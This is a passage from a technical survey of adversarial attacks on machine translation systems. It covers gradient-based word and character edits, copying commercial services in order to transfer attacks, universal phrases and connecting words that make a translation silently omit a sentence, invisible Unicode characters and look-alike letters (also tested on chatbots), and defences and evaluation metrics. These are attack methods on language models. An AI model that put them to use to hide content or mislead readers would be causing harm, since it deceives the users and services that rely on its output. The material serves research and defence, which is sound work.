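| *Auguste* | *Afuiguste* | Augustine | Rutgers | not given |
| *verdammt* | *öberdammt* | damn | (removed) | 0.52 |
| *Psychotherapeut* | *Psy6hothearpeiut* | therapist | psychopath | not given |
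| *Feministin* | *FbeminisMin* | feminist | ruin | 1.00 |
| *Wettbewerb* | *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt* | competition | throwaway | 0.70 |

The change from "therapist" to "psychopath" is the most alarming because it gives a named man a damaging label in an otherwise ordinary introduction. The original translation, "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist", was already odd and mistranslated *Geigenbauer*, which means "violin maker". The attack changed the translation to "a brick maker and a psychopath". The attacker had not edited *Geigenbauer*, so editing one source word also changed the translation of another.

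The *Feministin* attack has a perfect ratio because it changed only one word of the translation. It took two edits, an inserted *b* and a flip from *t* to *M*. A German reader would still recognise the word, so this is a clear failure of the model. But the original translation, "they've evolved to a safe feminist", was already wrong, since the German describes a woman who has become a visible feminist. The attack aimed for the second most likely word, so the model had ranked "ruin" just behind "feminist". The result reflects the weakness of a model trained on 210,000 sentence pairs as much as the skill of the attacker.

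In the last example, the attack aimed for the hundredth most likely word. Few readers would believe the resulting translation, which begins "A war is no longer a throwaway planet between states". The attack also made the source word unreadable, changing *Wettbewerb* (10 letters) to *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt* (16 letters) and keeping little of the original order. A German reader could guess from the sentence that a noun belongs there, but might well choose "conflict" instead of "competition". A good translator would not write "throwaway planet", but no translator could be expected to recover the original word.

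In all five cases, the attack edited the word whose translation it was meant to change. If the edited word is still legible, the wrong translation is a model error. But an edit that makes the word illegible comes close to deleting it from the source, so the word's disappearance from the translation is only weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

### Attacks that change whole words

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, attacked a model that took whole words as input. Their targeted attack forces one or more keywords into the translation, at any position. To illustrate the danger, they use an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters keep order. Changing *hilft* ("helps") to *verhaftet* ("arrests") in the German translation would make the sentence describe an arrest.

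Their loss compares raw scores before the softmax. If $z_i^{(w)}$ is the score of word $w$ at position $i$ and $k$ is the keyword, the loss is

$$L = \min_i \max\left(-\epsilon,\; \max_{w \neq k} z_i^{(w)} - z_i^{(k)}\right)$$

The inner difference is how far the keyword's score is below that of the best other word. Once the keyword leads by the margin $\epsilon$, raising its score further doesn't reduce the loss. The minimum selects the easiest position, so if the keyword is 2 points behind at the third word and 0.5 behind at the seventh, the attack works on the seventh. With several keywords, the loss excludes positions that one of them already occupies, so that the attack doesn't try to put two keywords in the same place.

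Seq2Sick repeatedly moves the input words' vectors along the gradient and replaces each one with the vector of the nearest real word. A penalty keeps most words unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues instead moved the vectors freely and looked for the nearest words only at the end, the attack failed on all 100 texts in a summarisation test.

They tested the full method on 500 short English sentences translated into German, with an average length of 11.5 words:

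| Keywords to insert | Success rate | Words changed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

These rates look far better than those of the character-level targeted attack, but the task was easier because the keyword could appear anywhere and the rest of the translation could change. The attack also changed 5.3 of 11.5 words, leaving only about half of the source sentence intact.

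The changes can also alter a sentence's meaning. To insert *Hund sitzt* ("dog sits"), the attack changed a sentence about two men in swimming trunks to begin "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". A translation of that sentence should contain *Hund*. Cheng and colleagues argued that their attacks preserve meaning because only 2.2% of 500 edited sentences changed sentiment in a summarisation test. This is weak evidence because replacing swimming trunks with a dog may not change a sentence's sentiment.

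The attack worked less well on a Transformer that used subword units, with a success rate 17% lower for a single keyword. Later methods were stronger. Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, also combine gradient steps with a return to real tokens, but they use a language model's vectors to measure how similar two tokens are. They choose the easiest position again after every step. On 1,000 sentences for each target language, their attack put the keyword into the output more often than Seq2Sick did:

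| Keyword | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "War" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| 2nd most likely word | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
| 10th | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| 100th | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

Unlike in the character-level experiment, the success rate of the new attack does not collapse for the hundredth-ranked word. One reason is that the attacker can choose the position where that word is closest in score to the top-ranked word. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues fixed the position in advance, the success rate dropped sharply. They also allowed more aggressive changes when gentler ones failed. For French, the similarity between the edited and original sentences fell from 0.91 with the second-ranked word to 0.84 with the hundredth.

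A successful attack may achieve little. In one of their examples, the source sentence says that no money from a "rescue package" should go to "additional bureaucracy". Changing "bureaucracy" to the fragment "workforc" made the French model write *programme de sauvetage* instead of *plan de sauvetage*. The attack inserted its keyword, *programme*, by editing a different part of the sentence, but the two French phrases mean nearly the same thing. Seq2Sick inserted a plural form of the keyword by changing "package" to "Programs", which the model translated correctly.

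### Protecting the source word

*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this kind of false success occurs in attacks on an English-Chinese Transformer. It used a bilingual dictionary to check the edited source sentences. An attack that inserted a word in the translation was invalid if the edits had added the word's English equivalent to the source, as was one that removed a word if the edits had removed its equivalent.

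Seq2Sick succeeded on 59.2% of the sentences, but 44.2% of its adversarial examples were invalid. Targeted Flips, a gradient attack that removes words, succeeded on 45.6%, with 67.7% of its examples invalid. Counting only valid examples, the success rates fall to about 33% for Seq2Sick and 15% for Targeted Flips.

Wu and colleagues then proposed a stricter test. The attacker chooses a source word and may edit only the other words, and the resulting output must contain no dictionary translation of the chosen word. This rule would exclude all five character-level examples above. It is too strict for spelling attacks, because a translator should be able to read *FbeminisMin*, but it does exclude cases in which the source word is no longer in the input.

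Their attack for the new test keeps a probability for every possible token at each position and adjusts these probabilities with gradients, while two language models penalise unnatural text. It removed the chosen word's translation in 72.9% of cases with the Transformer and 82.8% with an older recurrent model. Seq2Sick, adapted to the same rule, succeeded in 47.2% and 57.7% of cases. Replacing 30% of the tokens at random worked in only 10.6% and 14.9%, so the gradients made a large difference here.

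However, the edited sentences were often poor. People who rated 100 of them found 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. Even when the source word is protected, an attack may succeed partly because the sentence around it no longer makes sense.

### Goals beyond a single word

A new word in a translation doesn't always change what the sentence conveys, as the *programme* example shows. In *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) therefore try to change the overall category of the translation, such as its sentiment, without using the model's parameters. In one example, they replaced "desperate" with "upsetting" in a film review that contained the phrase "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". The French translation then described the film as light and moving.

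An attacker can also try to hide a whole sentence from the translation. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, look for one word to place between an ordinary sentence and a second one, such as "I planted the bomb", so that the model translates only the ordinary sentence. The attacker again uses the log-loss, minimising it on the original translation of the first sentence alone. A language model helps choose a word that keeps the combined text natural. The attack worked in more than half of cases against Marian and mBART50, two widely used families of Transformer translation models. Someone reading only the translation would have no sign that it omits a sentence visible in the source.

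Researchers also use gradient search to build harder tests for current systems. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens in English texts, which lowered the average score on xCOMET, a learned quality measure, from 0.93 to 0.82. They aimed to make the texts harder to translate in general, and the new texts did not have to keep the original meaning.

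Attackers have more freedom with speech than with text, because they can change a recording by amounts too small to hear. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the parameters of speech translation models to make them produce entire chosen sentences, such as "Are you insane?". They did this by adding faint noise to speech and by generating music that the models translated as speech.

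## Attacks on systems whose parameters are hidden

A commercial translation service returns a translation without revealing its model's parameters or, usually, the probabilities of the words in the translation. An attacker therefore cannot compute gradients on the service directly, but can still train a copy and compute gradients on that, exploit the way computers store text, or submit altered sentences and keep the ones the service translates worst.

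### Training a copy

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, copied the English-German services of Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences, collected the German translations and trained a Transformer on the resulting pairs, just as they would have with human translations.

On English-German news text, the copies scored almost as high as the services they imitated: 31.5 BLEU against 32.0 for Google, 32.4 against 32.9 for Bing, and 27.6 against 27.8 for Systran. Copying also worked for Nepali-English, which has much less training data. Google scored 22.1 there and the copy 22.0. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the English-German data could cost as little as $10 to collect.

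Two systems can have the same BLEU score and still make different mistakes, and an attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original. In a trial with their own German-English models, researchers measured this similarity by scoring one system's translations against another's. Two Transformers trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 BLEU against each other, while a copy scored 69.7 against its original. Even a copy with a different architecture, trained on translations of parliamentary debates instead of TED talks, scored 63.2. Copying therefore reproduces some distinctive features of a model's translations as well as their general quality.

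### From the copy to the original

The attack on the copy uses the gradient estimate described earlier to rank replacement tokens. It then runs the copy on the 50 top-ranked candidates at each position and keeps the most effective one. Checking at least ten candidates was critical to strong results.

These edits replace whole tokens, so the results do not measure sensitivity to typos. One example, however, changes a single character. Google correctly translated "I am going to die, it's over 100°F, help!" into German. When 100°F was changed to 102°F, the German translation gave the temperature as 22°C, which is room temperature.

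Wallace and colleagues tested two attacks on 200 news sentences. The targeted flip is meant to replace a randomly chosen word of the translation with its antonym. They barred the attack from adding the antonym's English equivalent or a synonym of it to the source, so that it could not succeed simply by putting the antonym's meaning there. The nonsense attack replaces as many source tokens as possible without changing the translation. For example, Google translated "miei llll going ro tobobombier the Land" into a fluent German sentence meaning "I will bomb the country".

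| Attack and service | Success on the copy | Share of those that transfer | Success on the service, all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip, Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | about 19% |
| Flip, Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | about 10% |
| Flip, Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | about 18% |
| Nonsense, Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | about 15% |
| Nonsense, Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | about 13% |
| Nonsense, Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | about 10% |

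The last column is the product of the two before it. Most attacks fail on the real service, but each attempt takes only one query. If each flip has a 22% chance of transferring and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will work with probability $1 - 0.78^{10} \approx 0.92$. Low transfer rates therefore make it hard to attack a particular sentence, but they do much less to prevent an embarrassing mistake somewhere in the service's output.

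An attack can work even without a copy of the target system. Adversarial examples built against an ordinary Transformer, trained on public data without help from Google, transferred to Google's system 8.8% of the time. Wallace and colleagues describe this as about half the copy's rate, which fits the 17.5% for nonsense attacks better than the 22% for flips.

### Phrases that disrupt almost any sentence

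A copy also lets an attacker look for one phrase that works on many sentences. The attacker starts with seven random tokens $t$, adds them to the end of each sentence in a batch, and averages the loss over the batch:

$$L(t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i + t,\; y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the copy's translation of $x_i$ without the phrase. Raising $L$ finds a phrase that changes the translation as much as possible. Lowering $L$ finds a phrase that leaves the translation unchanged, so the phrase, and often any text after it, disappears from the output.

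The phrase that disrupted Systran was the German word *Siehe* ("see") repeated seven times. With the phrase added, Systran's translations scored 5.46 BLEU against its translations of the same sentences without it. Two sets of seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the damage came from this particular phrase, not just from adding extra tokens.

The phrase that hides text worked on Bing for 76 of 100 test sentences. In one example, a passage about Donald Trump's birth ended with the phrase and the words "the secret code is HX532". The German translation contained only the passage about Trump. The same phrase works for most texts, so a service can block this attack by filtering the phrase. The attack in the previous section, which hides a whole sentence, is harder to block because it needs a new connecting word for each pair of sentences.

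### Making a service harder to copy

Wallace and colleagues suggest that a service should sometimes return a slightly different translation, chosen to mislead the training of a copy. For each request, the service would:

1. Produce its normal translation and 100 alternatives.
2. Discard the alternatives that overlap too little with the normal translation, as measured by BLEU.
3. Compute the gradient that each remaining alternative would contribute to a copy's training.
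4. Return the alternative whose gradient points furthest away from that of the normal translation.

The service doesn't have the attacker's copy, so it estimates these gradients with ten saved versions of a model of its own. If no alternative differs enough, it returns the normal translation.

In tests on local German-English models, 38% of nonsense attacks transferred from an ordinary copy to the original. The defence reduced this to 32.5%, 29.5% or 27.0%, depending on how much the returned translations could differ. Some transfer is probably unavoidable, because two models trained on separate halves of the same data shared 11.5% of successful attacks. Measured from that baseline, the strongest setting removed about 40% of the extra transfer from copying.

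This protection makes translations worse for ordinary users. In one setting, the service's score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU, while the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. One alternative translation replaced the correct "other places" with "another place in the country". The service must also generate 100 extra translations per request and compute gradients for them, which is a lot of computation for a modest reduction in risk.

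### Text that looks unchanged

Some edits require no copy of the model and are invisible to a reader. Computers store text as numbers, and the Unicode standard assigns a number to each of more than 140,000 characters. Some characters are invisible, some look the same as others, and some only control how the surrounding text appears. A translation model receives the stored characters rather than the text as it appears on screen.

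Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used four kinds of edit that exploit this difference:

| Edit | What a reader sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | *technology* | *te*, a zero-width space, *chnology* |
| Look-alike letter | *paypal* | *paypal* with a Cyrillic *а* in place of a Latin one |
| Reordering code | *1234* | a right-to-left code, then *4321* |
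| Deletion code | *really* | *rea*, *x*, a backspace, *lly* |

An invisible character inside a word can split it into unfamiliar units, much as a typo does. If the character is missing from the model's vocabulary, the model also receives an "unknown" marker. In one example, adding invisible characters to "The technology is there to do it" produced French output that repeated *la chnologie de l'environnement*. A look-alike letter turns a common word into a rare or unknown one. When Boucher and colleagues replaced a Latin *a* in "paypal" with a Cyrillic one, Google's English-Russian service produced *папа*, "father".

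Reordering codes exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left and often share a line with English. An attacker can use them to store text in one order and display it in another. In one example, an English request to send money showed account number 1234 on screen, but its French translation showed 4321. The model had translated the stored digits correctly. The fault was in the surrounding system, which displayed those digits to the user in reverse order.

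### Searching for invisible edits

Boucher and colleagues chose where to put their edits by differential evolution, a search method that needs only the translations and no probabilities or gradients:

1. Make 32 random sets of edits and translate the sentence with each.
2. Score each set by how many characters separate its translation from that of the clean sentence.
3. Combine existing sets into new ones, and keep a new set if it scores at least as well as the one it would replace.
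4. Repeat for up to ten rounds.

A list of numbers $p$ encodes the positions and types of the edits in each set. A new set takes some of its numbers from $p_a + F(p_b - p_c)$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three other sets and $F$ controls the step size. The whole search uses roughly 350 translations per sentence.

They attacked an English-French Transformer published by Facebook, using 500 sentences and up to five edits in each. Finding an adversarial example took 432 seconds on average. A single edit significantly lowered translation quality, and each further edit lowered it more. Three edits were enough to break most models across all the language tasks they tested. The search may have contributed little, because they observed that even randomly placed edits tended to be quite effective.

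The same edits can slow a service down. When the search was for the longest running time instead of the worst translation, reordering codes slowed the English-French model more than the other edits did. An attacker who sent many such sentences at once might be able to overload the service.

Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure service were also vulnerable, and sentences built to attack one often degraded the other's translations. But this test used only 20 sentences, each under 50 characters long, so five edits were a lot for each one. The test shows that the attack worked on commercial systems but doesn't measure how often it would succeed on ordinary documents.

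Two months earlier, *Fall of Giants* (2021) had already listed 24 zero-width characters that could mislead text-processing services. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), that attack also made Google Translate produce wrong results.

Larger language models had the same weakness, although the test did not involve translation. In *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) sent altered article titles to Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard and compared the answers with those for clean titles. Reordering codes and look-alike letters lowered the chrF similarity by 85% to 94%, while invisible characters lowered it by 30% to 61%.

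### Cleaning the input

A service can remove most of these edits before the text reaches the model. The simplest measure is to delete invisible characters. Some of the classifiers that Boucher and colleagues tested were unaffected by invisible characters, probably because their tokenizers already discarded them. But a multilingual service can't safely delete them all, because Persian, for example, uses the zero-width non-joiner inside many ordinary words.

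A program can apply deletion codes and pass on only the visible text. It can also put reordered text back into the order shown on screen. Hebrew and Arabic need care because Unicode stores their letters in reading order, so a program that arranged everything from left to right would give the model every Hebrew word backwards.

Look-alike letters are the hardest to remove. Many people mix languages within a sentence, as in "Hello папа", but few mix alphabets within a word. Boucher therefore proposes finding the main alphabet of each word and replacing any foreign letters with their look-alikes from that alphabet. Deleting suspicious words would be worse, because an attacker could then remove a word from the translation by changing one letter. The rule does not help when both letters belong to the same alphabet, as when scammers in July 2000 imitated PayPal's web address with a capital *I*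 in place of the final *l*.

A more general defence is to draw the text as an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and translate the result. The model then receives approximately what a person would see. On the 500 English sentences, this stopped all the attacks with invisible characters, reordering codes and deletion codes, and most of those with look-alike characters. It also lowered the BLEU score on clean text by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread unaltered words.

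These figures come from favourable conditions, since Boucher and colleagues rendered the text in one font and used an OCR program tuned to that font. A multilingual service would need OCR that reads every supported script well, and its errors would affect every user. Removing known control characters takes much less computation, so OCR makes more sense as a fallback for suspicious text than as a step for every request.

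OCR also has to be trustworthy. *Invisible Threats* examines a backdoor that makes an OCR program add invisible characters to its output when an image contains a certain pattern. Such patterns would not normally appear in images that a service draws itself, but a service that translates photographs could not keep them out.

### Learning from the drop in score

The search for invisible edits starts over with every sentence. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) instead trained a program, called an agent, to recognise promising edits in any sentence. In one of their examples, deleting a single character from a Chinese headline about a suicide bombing in Jerusalem changed the English translation to "eastern jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe".

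The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. It reads the source from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it with a similar one. A second network, the discriminator, checks whether the edited source still matches the correct translation. The agent earns a small reward while the discriminator accepts its edits. If it reaches the end of the sentence, it also earns the relative loss in BLEU:

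$$r = \frac{\text{BLEU}(y) - \text{BLEU}(y')}{\text{BLEU}(y)}$$

where $y$ is the translation of the original sentence and $y'$ that of the edited one. A fall from 40 to 30 BLEU therefore earns 0.25. The discriminator continues to learn during training, so the agent can't rely for long on edits that fool it but change the meaning.

Zou and colleagues compared the agent with a gradient search and with random character noise. People also rated how well a sample of the edited sentences kept the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows BLEU after each attack, with that rating in brackets:

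| Model under attack | Clean | Agent | Gradient search | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English Transformer | 44.06 | 35.48 (3.79) | 35.52 (3.88) | 34.44 (1.45) |
| Chinese-English recurrent model | 40.90 | 31.58 (3.81) | 32.94 (3.79) | 32.54 (1.44) |
| English-German recurrent model | 25.35 | 21.27 (3.95) | 19.42 (3.81) | 16.70 (2.32) |

For Chinese, the agent did about as much damage as the gradient search and preserved meaning about equally well. For English-German it did less damage, but it also changed less of the text. Random noise lowered BLEU at least as much as the agent in two of the three cases, but it often destroyed the meaning of the source, so its low scores are weaker evidence about the model. Once trained, the agent needs neither gradients nor a correct translation for each sentence it attacks.

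However, this attack uses some of the attacked model's parameters. The agent picks replacements that are close to the original token in the model's table of vectors, which a commercial service would not reveal. An attacker would have to take the vectors from another model, such as a copy. Training the agent would also require many translations from the service, which the provider could charge for or notice.

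### Attacks with one to five queries

Providers can limit how many similar sentences a customer submits, which would most hinder a search that needs hundreds of translations per sentence. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that would be much harder to stop this way. It collects the service's output for 50 texts, sorts them into three groups by meaning, and trains a small classifier to predict the group. It then replaces important words with synonyms that push the sentence towards the group furthest from it in meaning, and sends only the finished sentence, or the best five candidates, to the service.

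They tested the attack on Google, Ali and Baidu Translate. The table compares it with PROTES, an attack that searches by repeated queries. Each cell gives the relative loss in BLEU, followed by the average similarity between the edited and original sources:

| Service and target language | One query | Five queries | PROTES (35–57 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, French | 0.23 / 0.878 | 0.27 / 0.871 | 0.20 / 0.694 |
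| Ali, French | 0.41 / 0.881 | 0.49 / 0.878 | 0.38 / 0.677 |
| Baidu, French | 0.40 / 0.879 | 0.46 / 0.876 | 0.36 / 0.678 |
| Google, Chinese | 0.41 / 0.868 | 0.47 / 0.863 | 0.38 / 0.711 |
| Ali, Chinese | 0.57 / 0.866 | 0.64 / 0.863 | 0.64 / 0.669 |
| Baidu, Chinese | 0.57 / 0.873 | 0.60 / 0.870 | 0.68 / 0.669 |

A relative loss of 0.64 would lower a system's score from 30 BLEU to about 11. The 0.64 loss and the highest similarity, 0.881, come from different language pairs. PROTES degraded Baidu's Chinese translations more, but it changed the source sentences much more.

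The losses probably overstate the number of mistranslations. A synonym in the source can lead to a different but correct translation, which gets a lower BLEU score against the original reference, and a similarity score cannot distinguish these translations from errors. Wang and colleagues did not compare their method with randomly chosen synonyms, so it is unclear how much the classifier helps.

One possible defence is to have a language model paraphrase the input before processing it. In a test on classifying emotions, this reduced the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 40.8% to 21.4%. Warning the model about adversarial text reduced it only to 34.0%. Neither defence has a reported result for translation, where paraphrasing could introduce errors.

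### How vendors responded

Wallace and colleagues confirmed their attacks in April 2020 and reported them to Google, Bing and Systran, along with their proposed defence. Any retraining since then could have changed which examples work. A provider can't remove the weakness by blocking those examples, because an attacker can train a new copy of the system and find others.

The invisible edits have a known remedy, but more than two years after reporting the problem, Boucher found that almost none of the affected companies had changed their systems. The exception was Google Translate, which by late 2023 appeared to resist invisible characters and look-alike letters but remained vulnerable to reordering codes.

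Makers of programming tools reacted faster when Boucher and a colleague showed that reordering codes could also hide malicious instructions in source code. GitHub, Visual Studio Code and the Rust compiler added warnings. Boucher suggests several reasons for the difference, including the cost of retraining large models and disagreement over whether security teams or machine-learning teams should fix such faults. The cost of retraining is a weak excuse, since a service can filter control characters without changing the model.

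## Telling a model failure from a changed source sentence

If an edit changes what a sentence means, a good system should translate the edited sentence differently. If an attacker changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", a perfect translation of the new sentence would score badly against the original reference translation.

The vocabulary rule that Ebrahimi and colleagues used excludes some of these cases, but it doesn't measure how much of the source's meaning is preserved. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues proposed the more general criterion that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. They argued that researchers should measure both.

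### A score for both sides

Let $x$ be the original source and $\hat{x}$ the edited one. The reference is $y$, and the model's translations of the two sources are $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$. With a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, such as chrF, the source similarity and the relative damage to the translation are

$$s_{src} = \text{sim}(x, \hat{x}), \qquad d_{tgt} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\text{sim}(y, y_M) - \text{sim}(y, \hat{y}_M)}{\text{sim}(y, y_M)}\right)$$

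Dividing by the clean score makes languages easier to compare, since French-English translations start from higher scores than Czech-English ones. When a single number is necessary, Michel and colleagues add the two parts:

$$S = s_{src} + d_{tgt}$$

An attack succeeds if $S$ is above 1, meaning the translation lost a larger share of its score than the source did. The threshold is 1 because two kinds of useless attack score about 1. Leaving the sentence unchanged gives a similarity of 1 and no damage, so $S = 1$. Replacing it with unrelated text gives a similarity near 0 and damage near 1, so $S$ is again close to 1.

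### Two examples, one of them misjudged

Michel and colleagues show one successful and one failed attack on a French-English recurrent model. The successful one made three small edits to *Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès*, a sentence about putting money back into lawsuits. A French reader can easily understand the result, *Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès*. The model translated the clean sentence clumsily as "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" and the edited one as just "de plus". The source similarity is 0.809 and the damage is 0.841, so $S = 1.65$.

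The other attack swapped two pairs of letters in *C'était en Juillet 1969* ("It was in July 1969"), giving *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969*. Here the source similarity is 0.545 and the damage is 0, so $S$ is only 0.54. Yet the edited sentence is just as readable as the successful one. Its similarity is low because chrF compares sequences of one to six characters, and a swap breaks every longer sequence that contains either letter. Ignoring spaces, the counts are:

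| Sequence length | In the original | Intact after the swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 3 | 19 | 11 | 58% |
| 4 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 5 | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 25% |

The six shares average 0.545, the score the paper reports. In a sentence of 100 characters, two such swaps would leave a similarity of about 0.91. So chrF penalises the same typos far more in a short sentence than in a long one, although they are about equally easy to read in both.

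The damage score is misleading too. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. But the reference is "This is from July, 1969", and the attacked translation matches its first two words, which offset the missing "July" in the score. Such accidental matches should partly cancel out over a whole test set, but a judgment based on one short sentence can easily be wrong.

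### Three ways of choosing the edits

Michel and colleagues used the criterion to compare three gradient attacks, each of which made three substitutions per sentence:

- The unconstrained attack may replace a word with any other word in the vocabulary.
- The nearest-neighbour attack may choose only among the ten words whose vectors are closest to the original word's vector in the model.
- CharSwap exchanges neighbouring letters inside the word until the result is not in the vocabulary. If that is impossible, it repeats the last letter.

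In *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced *Pourquoi* with *construisant* ("building"), the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with *interrogez* ("interrogate"), and CharSwap replaced it with *Puorquoi*. Only the CharSwap version keeps the original meaning, so closeness in the model's table of vectors does not reliably indicate similar meaning.

All three attacks maximise a slightly different loss from the one described earlier:

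$$L_{adv} = \sum_t \log\left(1 - p(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

This loss rises little when an attack targets a word that the model already gets wrong. Lowering a correct word's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the loss by about 2.2, while lowering it further to 0.001 adds only 0.1. With the usual log-loss, the second step would add 4.6, more than the first.

On a French-English Transformer with subword units, which scored 59.65 chrF on clean text, the results were as follows, with the scores multiplied by 100:

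| Attack | Source similarity | Damage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 72.65 | 25.28 | 97.93 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.54 | 18.63 | 95.17 |
| CharSwap | 87.99 | 17.85 | 105.84 |

The unconstrained attack did by far the most damage to the translations, but it also changed the source more than twice as much as CharSwap did, and its sum was below 100. CharSwap was the only attack whose sum was above 100 for every model and language pair.

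CharSwap's margin here is modest, and chrF may be biased towards it, because a word with two swapped letters keeps most of its short character sequences, while a true synonym may keep almost none. Michel and colleagues checked this with METEOR, which also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches. On METEOR, the nearest-neighbour attack preserved Czech and German sources better than CharSwap did, but not French ones. The evidence that CharSwap preserves meaning best is therefore stronger for French than for Czech or German.

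### How well scores agree with people

To find the best substitute for human judgement, Michel and colleagues asked people to rate sentence pairs from 0 to 5. A 0 meant the meanings were completely different or one sentence was meaningless. A 2 meant some key information differed, and a 4 meant the meaning was essentially the same but some expressions were unnatural. A 5 also required both sentences to be well formed. Two people rated each pair, and if they disagreed, a third person decided.

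The raters saw 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, 300 from each attack, and 1,200 pairs of English references and translations. The table gives the correlation of each automatic score with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French sources, all attacks | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
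| French sources, unconstrained | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French sources, nearest neighbour | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French sources, CharSwap | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

chrF agrees best with people in every row, which is why the comparison of attacks uses it. But it is weakest on character edits. A correlation of 0.383 means that chrF accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ratings of CharSwap pairs. Part of the reason may be that people gave most of these pairs similar ratings, which would leave little variation to predict. The raters also had no special instructions about typos, so some may have marked down a misspelled sentence that they fully understood.

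chrF is therefore good enough to separate a word replacement from a typo on average, but not to decide whether a reader can understand a particular misspelling. Among the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5, 90% had a chrF above 78. The July sentence belongs to the other 10% if one accepts that its meaning survived. A rater might give its source pair a 4, the clean translation a 5 and the attacked translation a 2. On that scale $S$ would be $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, a clear success.

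The wording of the question also affects human ratings. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, warn against asking how "similar" two sentences are, because people may call them similar even when an important word differs. They recommend asking whether the changes preserve the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4.

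By this standard, two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms failed, averaging 3.28 and 2.70. One had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened the attack's limits to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its apparent success had depended on changes that people would not accept. These attacks were on text classifiers, and character edits raise a different problem.

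### Heavily edited words

For character edits, Morris and colleagues give a practical test: the meaning survives as long as readers can correct the misspelling. The calculation used for the July sentence shows how poorly chrF follows this test on three of the German sentences that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked:

| Edited text | chrF of the whole source sentence | Can a reader recover the original? |
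|---|---|---|
| *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969* | 0.54 | Yes |
| *FbeminisMin* | about 0.9 | Yes |
| *Psy6hothearpeiut* | about 0.8 | Probably |
| *erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt* | about 0.8 | No |

The last sentence keeps a high score because only one word is damaged, even though that word, *Wettbewerb* ("competition"), is the one the attack was aimed at. A limit on the share of edited characters has the same weakness. If the limit is 20%, an attacker can spread the edits over the sentence or use them all to make one noun illegible. The BLEU ratio that Ebrahimi and colleagues used for these attacks does not measure damage to the source sentence, since it compares only the translations.

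It is therefore better to check the edited word separately. One could show readers only the edited sentence and ask them to write out the original. The share who get the word right would then replace the guesses in the last column of the table.

### When an edit really does change the meaning

An edit can change the meaning of the source sentence, so the reference translation no longer fits. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a Chinese example in which an edit changed "huge" to "light", and no reference exists for the new sentence. Some researchers therefore allow edits that change the meaning and test the model without a reference. They translate both the clean and the edited sentence into the other language and back. If the edited sentence differs from its round-trip translation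 much more than the clean sentence does from its own, an error occurred in one of the translation steps.

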